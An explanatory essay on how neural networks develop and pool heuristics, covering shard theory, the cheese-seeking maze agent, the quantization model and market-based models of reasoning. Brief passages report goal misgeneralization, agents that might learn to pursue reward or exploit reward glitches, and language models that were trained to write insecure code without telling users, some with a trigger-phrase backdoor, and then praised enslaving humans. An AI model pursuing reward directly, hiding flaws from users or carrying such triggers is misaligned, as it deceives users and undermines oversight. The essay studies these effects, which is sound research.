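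Competition alone therefore doesn't fully describe training, because a mechanism that later disappears may have formed because of the one that replaces it. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) reports a related result for a simplified class of networks, where learning works like a race between pathways and the race favours representations the pathways can share.

### Why poor heuristics survive

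Many crude heuristics remain even if training selects among mechanisms. One reason is that a heuristic that is usually right leaves little error for a better mechanism to remove. Another is that inefficient circuits may shrink without disappearing, as in the formula for κ below 2. Early mistakes could also affect what the network learns later.

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, looked for early mistakes in a language model they trained on 100 million words, a small corpus by current standards. They tested saved copies of the model on 67 classes of grammatical contrast. Each class has 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a good model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

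In 24 classes, the model preferred the ungrammatical sentences on average both early and late in training, although in one of these it preferred the grammatical ones by the end. It preferred the grammatical sentences throughout in 34 classes and came to prefer them later in the other nine. Its preference did not change from correct to incorrect in any class. The lasting errors appeared about as early as the lasting correct preferences.

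The researchers suggest that the model first learns which words tend to follow each other, and that this heuristic sometimes gives the wrong answer. For example, "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical and "Patrick is about to talk to" is not. But "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does in a large collection of American English, so a model that relied on neighbouring words would prefer the second sentence. To prefer the first, the model has to connect "irritating" with the missing object at the end of the sentence.

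This explanation is promising but needs a proper test. Manna and colleagues judged by hand that it fits 12 of the 14 persistent errors for which they considered the comparison useful, but they had not yet compared the model with one that uses only pairs of words. They excluded five other classes because the sentences were badly matched. In one, the ungrammatical sentences often contained common phrases such as "gone to", while the grammatical ones used rare verbs such as "saluted". The errors may not be permanent, since GPT-2, which had much more training, did better on the same benchmark.

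The example also shows that a heuristic can be a poor guide to grammar and still be good for predicting text, which is the task the network is learning. "About" is much more likely than "irritating" after "is", so the model should keep that information. The model lacks a second mechanism strong enough to outweigh the heuristic when the sentence ends in the wrong place, and few training sentences produce the error that would train one.

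### Skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, put frequency at the centre of a theory of how networks improve. They propose that a network's abilities consist of separate units, called quanta, each of which it has either learned or not. It learns the most useful ones first, and the frequency with which text calls for them follows a power law. If the share of predictions that need the *k*th quantum is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), the loss after learning *n* quanta is approximately

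L(n) = L(∞) + A·n^(−α)

where L(∞) is the loss that would remain after learning all of them and A is a constant. The average loss therefore falls smoothly even if every skill arrives suddenly. For the Pythia language models, Michaud and colleagues measured α as about 0.083, so doubling the number of quanta would remove only about 6% of the loss that further learning could remove.

The theory worked well on an artificial dataset of 500 parity problems that appeared at different frequencies. Networks learned each problem abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

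The evidence from language models is much weaker. As models grow, most of their predictions improve at several sizes instead of in one jump. This could mean that each prediction depends on several quanta, or that learning isn't divided into units at all. Michaud and colleagues also grouped 10,000 predictions from a small Pythia model by how similarly training on them would change its weights. Many groups reflected a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in separate units.

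Later work only partly supports the theory. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law for such skills from a model of the data, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. The claim that networks tend to learn frequent skills first is therefore better supported than the claim that they learn each skill as a complete unit.

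The quantization model also describes learning in sequence more than competition. Its quanta take up limited space in the network but do not otherwise help or hinder one another. Michaud and colleagues suggest that letting some quanta depend on others might be more realistic. This would bring their model closer to Singh and colleagues' finding of shared parts.

### From small models to large ones

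Selection among mechanisms clearly happens in small networks. Researchers have changed its outcome by adjusting a mechanism's starting strength, the amount of training data, or the accuracy each strategy could reach. They could do this because they already knew which mechanisms to look for.

It is less clear that the same process shapes large language models. Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and learning speed to matter there too, but they point out that grokking depends on two groups of circuits, one learned quickly but inefficient and the other learned slowly but efficient. A language model needs many kinds of circuit, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these probably vary widely in learning speed and efficiency, so one need not suddenly replace another. The arithmetic heuristics in Pythia-6.9B, for instance, strengthened gradually, with no sign that they had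 replaced an earlier method.

Mechanisms can compete even when they grow gradually. In the toy model, both grow steadily even though one holds the other back. Researchers can use saved copies of a model to see when each mechanism became stronger, but not whether one limited the other. To test that, they would have to weaken one mechanism early in the training of a large model and see whether the one thought to compete with it then grew more than usual. Shard theory needs similar evidence for its claim that rewards strengthen particular shards in trained agents.

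## Do trained agents have several goals that switch with context?

The heuristics discussed so far mostly influence a model's answer. An agent, a system that acts over many steps, also needs influences on its next action, and some of these may look like goals. According to shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, training by reward gives an agent many such influences instead of one overall goal. Each influence, or shard, affects decisions mainly in contexts like those where it led to reward.

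### From juice to plans

Pope and Turner began with people and made three assumptions about the brain. First, the cortex starts with mostly random local connections, so genes do not wire in specific values. Second, the brain constantly learns to predict what it will sense next, and so builds a model of the world. Third, the brain also learns by reinforcement. Simple inborn circuits respond to things like sugar with a reward signal, which strengthens the thoughts and actions that came just before it.

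Suppose that a hungry baby happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and drink. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens a reflex to reach for any pouch in view. Later, the baby knows the room well enough to represent a pouch behind its back. If it turns round, sees the pouch and drinks, the reward also strengthens turning round, but mainly when the baby's model of the room includes juice behind it. Crude planning can develop in the same way. The juice shard is the whole collection of influences that these rewards produced.

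A simple form of reinforcement learning shows why such influences depend on context. Let an action's logit be a sum of cues, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where xᵢ is 1 if cue *i* is present and 0 if it is absent. If the agent takes the action and receives a reward R, each weight changes by

Δwᵢ = ηR(1 − p)xᵢ

where η is the learning rate and p is the probability that the agent gave the action beforehand. With η = 0.1, R = 10 and p = 0.5, every cue that was present gains 0.5 and every absent cue gains nothing. The action then becomes more likely wherever those cues return. Irrelevant cues gain too. If a red cup always stands beside the juice, its weight grows as fast as the weight for the juice. Pope and Turner do not commit themselves to this rule or any other for the brain, but their account needs something with a similar effect.

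On this account, the juice shard favours plans that lead to juice rather than to reward. A wire that stimulated the baby's reward circuit directly would lead the baby to drink less juice, so the shard would oppose it. Pope and Turner say that active shards "bid" for some plans and against others, and that a planner turns the bids into one course of action. They expect most shards to be about as sophisticated as a thermostat and to share a single model of the world, but some may be able to plan, and even to keep other shards from becoming active.

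Pope used this idea in 2023 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, to explain why people hide biscuits from themselves. Hiding them makes sense if seeing a biscuit triggers an influence that is otherwise inactive. Someone who placed fixed values on biscuits and fitness would gain nothing by hiding the packet, because they would weigh the two the same way whether or not they could see it.

The claims about people and about AI need separate evidence. Neural networks start with random weights, so the claim about AI doesn't depend on the disputed assumption about the cortex. Finding several goals in a network also wouldn't show that people's values form in the same way. Pope links the two claims because he thinks the best way to give AI human-like values is to reproduce the process that forms them in people, and that deep learning already resembles that process. Among other evidence, he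 cited on AXRP that researchers can predict recordings of brain activity from a language model's activity, and that they can do this better with a trained model than an untrained one. This is evidence that brains and language models represent language similarly, but it doesn't show that they form similar values.

### Cheese in the wrong place

The main experiment on the AI claim used a simulated mouse in a maze. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained a network with 3.5 million weights to guide the mouse through random mazes without loops. The network takes a small image of the whole maze as input and outputs a probability for each move. In training, the mouse received a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right instead. Researchers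 call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

To earn the reward, the mouse had to find the square with the cheese, not just go to the top right. The network must therefore have learned to respond to the cheese as well as to that region.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied what determines whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the top-right corner. They ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept 5,239 in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. They then tried to predict from three distances whether the mouse would reach the cheese.

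| Distances used for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess that the mouse reaches the cheese) | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| All but the straight line from the cheese to the corner | 75.9% |
| All but the number of steps from the fork to the cheese | 81.9% |
| All but the straight line from the fork to the cheese | 81.7% |

The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance grew. Mini and colleagues take this as evidence that the network pursues different goals in different contexts, rather than choosing at random. They point to the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which an agent that only minimised its travel time would ignore, because the walls make it irrelevant to the length of the trip. But the evidence for the effect of this distance is thin. Leaving it out lowers prediction accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and its correlation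 with the number of steps is 0.89. Across 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, the other two distances always had the expected effect, while this one had no effect in three networks and the opposite effect in one.

### Moving the target from inside

About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. The researchers looked through them by eye and found 11 with high values at the position of the cheese. They tested these channels by replacing their activity with activity from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

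The effect was weaker when averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. The swap changed the move probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the other maze's cheese was in a random place and 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Such an average can hide large changes at a few forks, but Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the difference was smaller than they would expect if the channels carried only the position of the cheese.

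They also set a single number in one of the 11 channels to 5.5, leaving the layer's other 32,767 numbers alone. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Their score for a target *n* moves away is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

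In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, P averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. P is not a success rate, since a path with nine easy moves at 95% probability and one decisive turn at 2% scores 0.65, although the mouse would almost never complete it. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

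In another experiment, the researchers recorded the layer's activity with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese present and once without. They called the difference the cheese vector and subtracted it at every later step. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the fork fell from 81% to 3%. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the mouse more likely to go there. Combining the two edits could make the mouse ignore the cheese and go further into the corner.

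### Two goals, one goal or a set of habits

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals that depend on context. Their edits partly support this, because they could weaken one tendency and leave the other working. But "cheese" and "corner" do not describe the behaviour completely. In some mazes the mouse settles somewhere else, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it less likely to head for the corner.

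A single goal could explain much of the same data. The network might steer only toward cheese, but register cheese weakly when it is far from the region where it always used to be. The mouse would then go to cheese that the network registered strongly, and otherwise to the place where cheese normally is. This fits the effects of all three distances. It would also explain why subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. Adding the vector did not make the mouse more likely to seek cheese, as it should have if the vector represented the strength of the attraction. The vector also worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position, as one would expect if subtracting it hid the cheese at one location.

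The 11 channels raise the same question. If you change a person's belief about where their keys are, they will walk to a different room, but they will still want their keys. Turner, who supervised the project, has replied that a "motivation" in a network is shorthand for whatever circuitry draws the agent toward a target that normally tracks the cheese. Its parts need not look like motivation when studied alone. This definition is reasonable, but it makes two goals hard to distinguish from one goal with faulty perception. A better experiment would put two rewarding objects in the maze and try to change which one attracts the mouse more, without changing the network's record of where they are.

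The mouse may also have habits of moving in particular directions. A later analysis of the same network found a channel near the output that acts as a signal to go up. When the signal was strong and the cheese was in its training region, the route to the cheese almost always led up. When the signal was strong but the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time and usually missed the cheese. Similarly, when a channel for "right" was strong and the cheese was outside its training region, the mouse went right in 98% of cases, although the cheese lay that way in only 33%. Silencing the "up" channel increased the share of mazes in which the mouse reached cheese in the bottom-right corner from 40% to 52%.

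This is direct evidence of a signal that was reliable in training but not elsewhere. The network may still have goals, because earlier layers have to determine when to send the signal and may do so by representing a target. The experiments make it unlikely that the network simply learned to seek cheese wherever it is. They provide less evidence about whether what it learned is best described as two goals, and very little about agents that are much larger or have memory.

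### Are human values learned from scratch?

People familiar with behaviour genetics have criticised shard theory's assumption about the cortex. In studies of twins and adopted children, genetic differences account for a good part of the variation between people in almost every measurable trait. This share, called heritability, averaged 49% in a 2015 review of 17,804 traits, and is about 40% for political values. For some traits, including intelligence, it rises between infancy and adulthood. Critics argue that it should fall if genes only set up the brain's starting point and experience shaped it after that.

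Pope said on AXRP that he doesn't hold a blank-slate view and that his default guess for any trait is that genes and environment matter about equally. He thinks genes act mostly through the reward circuits. For example, a person whose circuits respond strongly to sugar is more likely to grow up liking sweets, even though no gene specifies a liking for ice cream. When the host, Daniel Filan, asked how circuits for sugar or smiles could influence how often someone prays, Pope suggested that genes might affect how rewarding a person finds feelings such as awe.

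Heritability figures can't decide this, because they measure how much genetic differences matter, not how genes have their effect. But the reply makes the theory harder to test, because for almost any heritable value, someone could propose an inborn reward that might have produced it.

An experiment on rats further challenges the original account. Researchers sprayed very salty water into the rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, and the rats immediately went to the sprayer and tried to get salt water from it, though they had never been rewarded for doing so. Pope proposes that inborn circuits learn which things in the rat's model of the world predict a salty taste, and can make those things attractive when the body needs salt. This is plausible, but it adds a mechanism to the simple account in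 which reward strengthens whatever came before it.

Shard theory and the researcher Steven Byrnes's model may be closer than they sound. LawrenceC, who summarised shard theory in nine theses in 2022, contrasted it with Byrnes's model, which seemed to include complex inborn drives such as disgust. Byrnes replied that he more or less agrees that genes can specify only rewards, learning methods and a few reactions. He thinks disgust combines an inborn reaction with learned ideas about what is disgusting, and that the brainstem circuit behind it also receives tastes and smells directly.

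For AI, the dispute matters mainly to Pope's proposal to copy how people acquire values. If kindness depends on inborn circuits that nobody has identified, rewarding an AI for kind behaviour may leave out something essential.

### What counts as a shard?

Pope and Turner define a shard by its history, as the influences that grew out of similar rewards. This definition does not specify which neurons belong to a shard, or where one shard ends and another begins. One reader of their 2022 account asked whether the theory adds anything to the fact that neural networks learn to respond to context. On AXRP, Pope declined to say whether the same shard can both suggest plans and judge them, because he saw no evidence favouring either answer.

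Turner has accepted part of this criticism. He wrote that the name "shard theory" may have been a mistake, because the work did not yet make precise predictions. He did offer an informal prediction about an agent that learns to solve mazes in which the exit is red and always in the right half. The agent should learn both to go right and to go to red things, and should be able to do either competently when the other cue is missing. The prediction would fail if the agent wandered aimlessly whenever it saw nothing red.

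Shard theory also rules some things out. For example, Pope and Turner say it predicts that people will not become timid near tall sunflowers, since nothing in their past would have rewarded it. But hardly any other theory predicts such timidity either, so this is little evidence for shard theory over its rivals. Cases where the history of rewards predicts something surprising would be much more useful. Pope and Turner also mention a pigeon experiment that seems to contradict their explanation of why people stick with a losing course of action.

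A more practical definition might call part of a neural network a shard if removing it weakens one tendency, other tendencies survive, and its influence is strongest in situations like those that led to reward in the past. The machinery for finding cheese partly meets all three conditions, although it may be machinery for perception.

### Pressure toward a single goal

Another objection is that shards may not last in a capable agent. An agent whose preferences change with context can waste what it has. Suppose that a robot near a juice stall will pay a coin to swap a toy for juice, and that near a toy shop it will pay a coin to swap the juice back. Each round trip costs two coins and leaves it where it started. According to the coherence argument, a capable agent will learn to avoid such losses. Under standard assumptions, an agent with fully consistent preferences chooses as if it were maximising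 expected utility,

EU(plan) = Σ p(outcome | plan) × u(outcome)

with the same utility function u in every context. Shards that could plan might reach this point by bargaining with one another, for instance by agreeing not to undo each other's trades.

Pope told AXRP that he used to expect shards to make every such bargain, but now thinks this would take far too much computation. The agent would have to predict which contexts it will meet and how much weight each shard deserves in them. Twenty features that can each be present or absent give more than a million contexts. Pope also thinks a network's internal judgements are too unreliable to serve as a utility function. If you searched for the sentence that a small sentiment classifier rated most positive, you would probably get nonsense that exploits the classifier's errors.

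Pope also objects that a utility function can describe anything, even a brick, so the description alone predicts nothing. He is right about the formula, but his objection is less convincing against the practical worry. An agent can remove its most damaging inconsistencies without working out a complete utility function, and might then pursue a few goals quite consistently. Pope's arguments make perfect coherence unlikely, but they do not show how coherent a capable agent would become.

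Critics add that it is hard to predict what a mixture of shards would become once the agent started to reflect on them. Training an AI to value diamonds might also give it influences that favour glittering things or stones cut in a certain style, and others that merely helped it think. People have conflicting values too, and someone who cares more about nearby strangers than distant ones could decide to care more about the distant ones or less about the nearby ones. On this view, the strongest influence need not win, so we could find a diamond shard in a network and still know little about what the agent would eventually do. Some researchers expect the parts to reach a lasting bargain instead of one part winning, an idea called coalitional agency.

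Training might also favour reward itself as a goal. LawrenceC argues that as developers train agents on a wider range of tasks, fewer simple substitutes for the reward will work on all of them. Agents that represent the reward and pursue it directly would then do best. In the discussion under the summary, a defender of shard theory answered that training can strengthen only what an agent has tried. If a sequence of 300 precise moves in the game StarCraft triggered a glitch worth a million points, training would not push an agent to use the glitch unless the agent had already stumbled on that sequence.

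This reply is sound for rewards that the agent never encounters, but an easy trick that it finds early could still come to influence it strongly. Byrnes pointed out that developers would also notice such tricks and change the training. He compared an agent that avoids them to a person who has never tried cocaine and avoids it because they know they would become addicted. LawrenceC still thought reward-seeking quite likely by default, though not inevitable.

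### Characters in a language model

Newer evidence comes from language models, although it concerns characters more than goals. On AXRP, Pope described a method in which researchers label passages of training text as showing good or bad behaviour. The trained model then behaves well when its prompt contains the "good" label. The same weights can therefore produce both kinds of behaviour, depending on a cue in the text.

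In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained several language models, including GPT-4o, on examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user it is insecure. The models then sometimes gave malicious advice or wrote that AI should enslave humans, even in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on examples that contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present behaved badly only when the prompt contained it. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the models did not behave badly in unrelated conversations.

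The trigger's effect is what we would expect from an influence that context activates. The spread to unrelated subjects fits less well with a collection of narrow shards. If training had strengthened only the influences involved in writing bad code, the models' advice on other subjects should have stayed much the same. It seems more likely that training changed something broad, such as the kind of character the models were portraying.

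In 2026, Christina Lu and colleagues found a variable of this kind by recording the activity of several models playing many characters. The main difference between the characters was how much each resembled the usual helpful assistant. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own inner workings, often moved a model away from the assistant. Keeping the model's activity within a fixed range along this scale made its behaviour more stable. These results suggest that models have a default character that others can replace, rather than many characters with equal influence.

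Characters are not quite shards, because a model can learn to imitate many of them by predicting text from different writers, before anyone trains it with rewards. Changing character also seems to alter many tendencies together, whereas under shard theory several separate influences should be active at once and compete over the same decision. Betley and colleagues' models also learned from written examples, so even the trigger experiment shows only that training can tie behaviour to a context, not that rewards build shards.

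## Can a market model how partial heuristics are pooled?

Shard theory describes influences that bid for plans, but it gives no exact rule for combining the bids or for changing an influence's strength after a reward. A market has rules for both. The price combines the views of traders who disagree, and traders who bet well have more money for the next bet.

### Two traders and one price

Suppose two traders have 50 cents each and bet on whether an event will happen. Trader A gives it a probability of 0.9, and trader B gives it 0.4. Each bets all its money, dividing it between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them.

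| | Trader A | Trader B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on "yes" | $0.45 | $0.20 | $0.65 |
| Bet on "no" | $0.05 | $0.30 | $0.35 |
| Money if the event happens | $0.69 | $0.31 | $1.00 |

The "yes" bets make up 65 cents of the dollar at stake, so the price, read as a probability, is 0.65. If the event happens, the "yes" bets share the whole dollar, and A ends up with 0.45/0.65, or 69 cents. If each trader then gives the next event the same probability it gave this one, the new price is 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.4 = 0.75, which is closer to A's view.

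In general, if trader *i* has a share wᵢ of the money and a belief pᵢ, the price and the trader's new share after the event happens are

p = Σ wᵢpᵢ and wᵢ′ = wᵢpᵢ/p

The second formula is Bayes' rule. If wᵢ is the probability beforehand that trader *i*'s forecasts are the right ones to use, wᵢ′ is the probability afterwards. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove this for traders who follow the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that maximises the long-run growth of wealth. In this market, Kelly betting leaves each trader with the same amount of money as the bets in the table do.

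They also prove a limit on how much worse the market price can forecast than any one trader. A forecast's log loss is −ln of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Over any sequence of events, the market's total log loss exceeds trader *i*'s by at most ln(1/wᵢ), where wᵢ is the trader's starting share of the money. With a thousand equally rich traders, this limit is about 6.9, however long the sequence is. The proof depends on the fixed supply of money, because a trader who beat the market by more than this would have to own more money than exists.

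A pool of crude rules can therefore forecast almost as well as its best member, even if no rule improves. In a simulation with 100 traders whose beliefs were random and never changed, the price closely followed the observed frequency of the event. The guarantee is only relative to the best trader, so if every trader forecasts badly, the market may too.

The price here is an average of probabilities, whereas the last layer of a network adds log-odds. This difference comes from the betting rule, not from markets in general. If each trader instead bought shares in proportion to the gap between its own log-odds and the price's, purchases would match sales when the price's log-odds equaled the traders' average, which happens at a price of 0.71.

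### Prices for unproved statements

The most developed market model of reasoning is about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory requires a reasoner to be certain of every logical consequence of what it knows. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must already be certain of it. Anyone who has not calculated the digit needs a probability between 0 and 1 instead.

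*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats every statement in a formal language as an asset. One share pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 75 cents means the reasoner gives it a probability of 75%. Each day a separate process, such as a theorem prover, adds to a list of proved statements. The traders are computer programs that use past and present prices to determine what to buy and sell. They must be efficient, meaning their running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

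A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Garrabrant and colleagues calculate these gains and losses by valuing the trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false to sentences that is compatible with the proofs so far. A market is a "logical inductor" if no efficient trader can exploit it.

Suppose a share in a statement costs 45 cents and a share in its double negation, which must have the same truth value, costs 50. Each day, a trader can buy 0.05 shares of the cheaper one and sell 0.05 of the more expensive one, for a guaranteed profit of a quarter of a cent. If the gap lasted, the trader would have a dollar after 400 days and could keep profiting forever. The criterion therefore requires the gap to shrink toward zero. Similarly, if a price kept swinging between 30 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell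 high without end, so every price must settle down.

Similar arguments show that the settled prices obey the laws of probability, and that a statement's price settles at 0 only if someone can disprove it and at 1 only if someone can prove it. Prices can also reflect a pattern long before the proofs arrive. For example, if no efficient program can predict the late digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, lists twelve properties that researchers have wanted from such a reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the market so that a computer can run it and efficient traders cannot exploit it, and the other ten properties followed from these two.

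Such a market does not obviously exist, because its prices and trades depend on each other. Consider a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 or above would profit at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring a trader's orders to change smoothly with the price, so a trader that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between. Their algorithm can then find prices each day at which the traders, each with a limited budget, can gain almost nothing in total.

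As a model of heuristics, logical induction shows that many narrow strategies can together produce good reasoning even if none of them covers the whole subject. But the traders include every efficient program, and some of these run general algorithms, so the theory doesn't imply that good reasoning has to consist of crude rules.

It also gives no useful guarantee about the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses resources inefficiently and its good properties may take an extremely long time to appear.

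### Hypotheses that bid to act

A logical inductor forms beliefs but doesn't choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach to an agent that makes a series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each. Here, a hypothesis is a program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward for it. The agent also estimates the reward it will get.

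An agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis forever keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it infinitely often by following its recommendation, and the hypothesis's total shortfall in those tests must grow without limit. The agent can therefore disregard a hypothesis's higher promises only if the hypothesis has fallen far enough short in tests.

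Suppose that in each round the agent chooses between a sure payment of *x*, which varies, and a bet on a remote binary digit of π that it cannot predict. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. A hypothesis that recommends the payment and promises *x* always delivers that amount, so the agent's estimate cannot stay below *x*. A hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.49 earns 0.5 on average, so the estimate cannot stay below 0.49 either, and the same holds for any promise below 0.5. Since the agent must not overestimate, it has to earn the larger of *x* and 0.5 on average. It can do so only by taking the payment when *x* is above 0.5 and the bet when *x* is below 0.5.

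Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the action and keeps the reward. If a hypothesis bids 0.7 and earns 0.6, its wealth falls by 0.1, so it cannot keep overpromising for long.

A good hypothesis could also run out of money through bad luck, so every hypothesis receives a small allowance, such as 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis *i* in round *n*. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so it can always try again eventually. But the combined amount handed out per round shrinks toward zero, which means the agent loses less and less on average by testing bad hypotheses.

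Like logical induction, this theory gives guarantees only in the limit. A rational agent may bet badly on digits of π for any finite number of rounds. The agent also learns to maximise only the current reward, ignoring how its actions affect later decisions. Neither theory provides a practical algorithm or predicts what a system with a fixed amount of training will do.

### Learning systems built as markets

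Researchers have also built working systems this way. In the "bucket brigade", which John Holland described in the 1980s, simple if-then rules bid for the right to post messages on a shared board, and later rules paid the earlier ones that had enabled them to act. Eric Baum's 1999 Hayek machine had stricter ownership rules. At each step, the highest bidder bought the right to act from the previous owner and collected any reward its action brought.

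Suppose that it takes three agents in turn to earn a reward of 10:

| Agent | Pays for the right to act | Sells it for | Reward | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

A receives no reward, but it profits because B would pay 5 for the state in which A left the task. The prices spread credit for the final reward back along the chain without any agent needing to represent the whole plan.

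*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies Baum's design to language models. Each trader is an AI agent with one prompt for deciding when to bid and another for deciding what to do. All the agents use the same model, whose weights stay fixed. Agents pay rent, and those whose wealth falls below zero leave the market. The system creates new agents by varying the prompts of rich ones ("exploitation") or correcting the prompts of failed ones ("exploration"). The first time a new agent can bid, it bids slightly more than its highest competitor, so it gets at least one trial.

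The main result is that agents that could each write only short answers went from 15.9% to 57.0% on a set of maths problems. The same model working alone without that restriction scored 51.9%. But 57.0% was the market's best run, and its average was 43.9%, so the usual outcome was worse than that of the single agent. The market did better on financial research, where each agent had access to only one tool:

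| Version | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Full market | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without exploitation | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without exploration | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| Single agent with every tool | 45.0% | 45.0% |

Removing the auction lowered the average by 4.5 percentage points, much less than removing either method of creating new agents did. Replacing and revising agents, rather than prices, therefore seems to account for most of the benefit on this task.

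*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes markets of only 10 to 17 agents. When the researchers added an agent with access to every tool, its copies briefly multiplied and then fell back to one, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. This suggests that a market can preserve narrow skills alongside a general one, at least in a small population. The researchers still plan to compare the markets with stronger single models that use the same amount of compute.

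Other experiments with markets of language models have had mixed results. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), a market of small models on a research task achieved 82% of the accuracy gain from using a larger model, at about a tenth of the larger model's cost. But *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that prices in a standard laboratory market came less close to the theoretical equilibrium when language models traded with each other than when humans did. A market's guarantees depend on how its traders behave, so letting models trade does not ensure that those guarantees hold.

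### A network rewritten as a market

All these systems are markets by design. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) argues that neural networks are also a special case of market algorithms. Its proof covers networks in which every layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative numbers with zero.

In their construction, the state of the market is the activity of the current layer. Each agent can only apply one particular matrix and set of constants, and only the agents that match the network's actual layers have money. At each step, the agent for the next layer buys the right to act and carries out that layer's calculation, so the market computes exactly what the network does. The last agent receives a reward equal to minus the network's error.

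This theorem has little bearing on competing heuristics. Each trader is a whole layer, and only one trader with money is available at each step, so there is no competition. The construction also starts from a finished network, with money assigned by hand to the right agents. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh state that the equivalence covers only the calculation of an output. Their market would learn by moving wealth between agents, whereas networks learn by backpropagation, the standard way of calculating the gradient.

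There is a closer connection between markets and backpropagation in the way that prices pass backwards through a chain of production. Suppose that a factory gets three extra units of output from each extra unit of input, and that the output sells for 2. It should offer up to 6 for another unit of input:

price of input = extra output per unit of input × price of output

Backpropagation uses the same formula. If raising one neuron's activity by 1 raises a later neuron's by 3, and each unit of the later activity reduces the error by 2, then raising the earlier neuron's activity by 1 reduces the error by 6. When there are several outputs, both calculations add up the contributions from each. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh derive this correspondence for markets with many goods, extending a result that John Wentworth described for a single chain in 2018. Their derivation requires stable prices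 and a fixed set of production links.

The result concerns the *signal* for learning, which a market may respond to differently from a network. Gradient descent adjusts existing weights, whereas a market without gradients has to try new agents and see which make money. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that this is less efficient and that their market would have to store many more agents than a network of the same size has parts.

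### Coalitions of goals

A market can settle bets between heuristics that make forecasts once the outcome is known, but no outcome proves that one goal is right and another wrong. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, has proposed a theory of "coalitional agency", in which an agent consists of subagents that cooperate and compete, and each subagent may consist of smaller ones. Ngo suggests using prediction markets to combine the subagents' beliefs, auctions to choose their actions and voting to settle their values. An auction suits actions because a plan usually works only if one subagent controls all its steps.

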